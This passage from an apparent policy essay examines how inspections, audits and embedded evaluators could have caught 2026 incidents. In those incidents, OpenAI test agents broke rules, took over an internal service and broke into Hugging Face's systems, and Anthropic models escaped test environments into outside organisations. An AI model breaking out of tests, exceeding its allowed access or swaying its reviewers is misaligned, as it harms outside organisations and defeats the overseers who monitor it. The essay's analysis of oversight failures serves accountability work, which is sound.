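| 5–7 July | A second alert led responders to find that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI shut it down, made changes and resumed its cyber tests | Who decided to resume, and on what evidence? |
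| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Did any alarm go off? |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after | Would OpenAI have noticed if Hugging Face hadn't disclosed an intrusion on 16 July? |

OpenAI detected the intrusion 54 days after its staff first saw agents break the rules. In early July, the company's incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages, although one team had seen such messages in May and responders had linked them to the alert in June. The monitoring had produced warnings, so the failure was largely that the company did not act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

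An approved monitoring plan that began at release would not have covered the intrusion, because it happened during internal testing and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

A plan that also covered internal use could have helped. OpenAI says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, it already had a suitable monitor but wasn't using it on these tests. To measure a model's full ability, a developer has to switch off the safeguards that block its actions, but it can still monitor the model. A reviewer could have noticed the gap by asking which sessions OpenAI monitored. They could also have asked for a rule that any unauthorised internet access stops a test until a named manager restarts it. That rule would have applied by 26 May, but it would have helped only if people followed it.

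An inspection could have found the problem sooner if it had fallen in the 46 days between 26 May and the start of the break-in on 11 July. A yearly visit on a random date would have had about a one in eight chance of doing so. The inspector would then have had to pick the right alert. This would have been fairly easy after 27 June, because the responders had already connected the alert with the agents' message board. Before that, only one team may have known about the evidence.

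### What METR's investigation could and couldn't reach

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood investigate the incident at its offices. This was closer to an audit than an inspection because METR is a private body, but it is the best available example of outsiders examining a serious AI incident.

OpenAI first invited the three reviewers for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August, for six days in total. They received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, or about 72 per person per day, so they relied heavily on AI to read them. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, found the AI analysis "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The models doing the analysis were similar to those involved in the incident.

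The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said their view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days. If they had published after the first two visits, parts of their account would have been wrong. An inspector therefore needs the right to return and to ask for missing data.

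OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. The researchers mainly answered questions about what the agents did and why, rather than how staff handled the alerts. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said they had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part.

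The investigators also could not run the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too, according to a passage quoted in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. A month before the report came out, METR had proposed that investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would also try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

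Some commenters on the forum argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite METR next time. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the work. It says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, but admits that fear of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

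The commenters' objection is strongest on scope. METR published embarrassing findings, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack, so OpenAI's influence did not prevent a critical report. But the findings can't reassure anyone about events OpenAI excluded.

### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also got from test environments into the real systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three organisations were affected and that the faulty tests dated back to April. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is investigating these breaches too.

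A plan that began at release would also have missed these breaches. But an inspector could have anticipated them more easily than the events at OpenAI, because the developer wrongly believed it had sealed the environments. An inspector could have tested each one by trying to reach a harmless outside server from inside it. At least three months passed between the first faulty tests and the disclosure, so a quarterly check would probably have caught the fault before Anthropic disclosed it, though perhaps not before the first breach.

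A case involving OpenAI and Australia's Medicare system raises the separate problem of how quickly a developer reports what it knows. The access took place in June. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later depending on the date in August.

A plan with a 72-hour deadline for telling affected organisations would have made that delay a clear breach, provided the plan covered the activity involved. An inspector who compared OpenAI's incident records with its outgoing reports in late August could have found the unreported incident. Finding it in June or July would have been much harder, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed it.

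### Yearly audits, investigations and resident evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. Examining practices as well as released models matters in light of the 2026 incidents, because an auditor who examined only released models would have had no reason to open the records of internal tests.

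A yearly audit covers the whole plan, including the parts where nothing has gone wrong, and lets auditors compare one year with the next. But a new fault would last six months on average before the next audit, and an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

An investigation after an incident is better focused, because investigators know which weeks and systems to look at. But it depends on somebody noticing the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity. If neither the developer nor the victim notices, nothing triggers an investigation. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress quoted in The Indian Express, said he couldn't be sure the OpenAI incident was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary. He wants to make reporting mandatory.

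Evaluators who work permanently inside a developer can look at an alert on the day it arrives. At OpenAI, they would have had two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the break-in to ask why the test was still running. But they would have needed to receive the alerts directly, because working on site doesn't help if the developer chooses what they see. They might also come to trust the developer too much, as may have happened with the FDA investigators who kept returning to the same factories.

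They also have limited time. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer, since they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He compared them unfavourably with the teams of examiners inside large banks. Six people could still follow the most serious alerts if someone else routinely compared the plan with the records in a yearly audit.

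### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence" and said that companies and assessors should settle the scope and access before testing begins. At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluation but doesn't specify how to carry it out.

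As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. A contract that Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

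Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October it announced that METR had begun receiving access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help criminals or competitors. The company therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

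Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

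Without access to customer data, METR can't read the real conversations behind an alarm about misuse. It can use planted sessions and overall counts, but it would have to take Anthropic's word for whether staff dismissed the right alarms.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has this lowest level of access while it reviews a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

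In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This kind of disagreement is valuable because a threshold in a plan is of little use if the company alone decides when its models have crossed it.

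Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. That is better than the summer pilot at OpenAI, whose terms didn't let METR and Redwood independently disclose redactions in their public summary.

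OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks.

### Evaluators whom the developer chooses

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess. The letter also asks for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

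The objection to Accenture's role is reasonable even if its staff are honest. If Faculty reported that Anthropic's monitoring was poor, Accenture could lose the evaluation contract and damage a larger partnership. The auditors in Gujarat, whom the factories chose and paid, had a weaker conflict of interest and still reported far too little pollution.

METR avoids the payment problem but depends on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A legal right of access would remove most of that pressure. A public authority could also assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat trial, so that a harsh report wouldn't lose them the next job. Developers would object that a right of access exposes their trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute,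 replies that inspectors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

The developers have some reason to worry about security. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An inspector who held several developers' secrets would be an attractive target.

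A common fund wouldn't immediately produce enough evaluators either. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months and still struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. One proposal to protect trade secrets would worsen the shortage by barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord needed a separate team of six, evaluators would have to hire 36 specialists, many of whom the same companies would like to employ.
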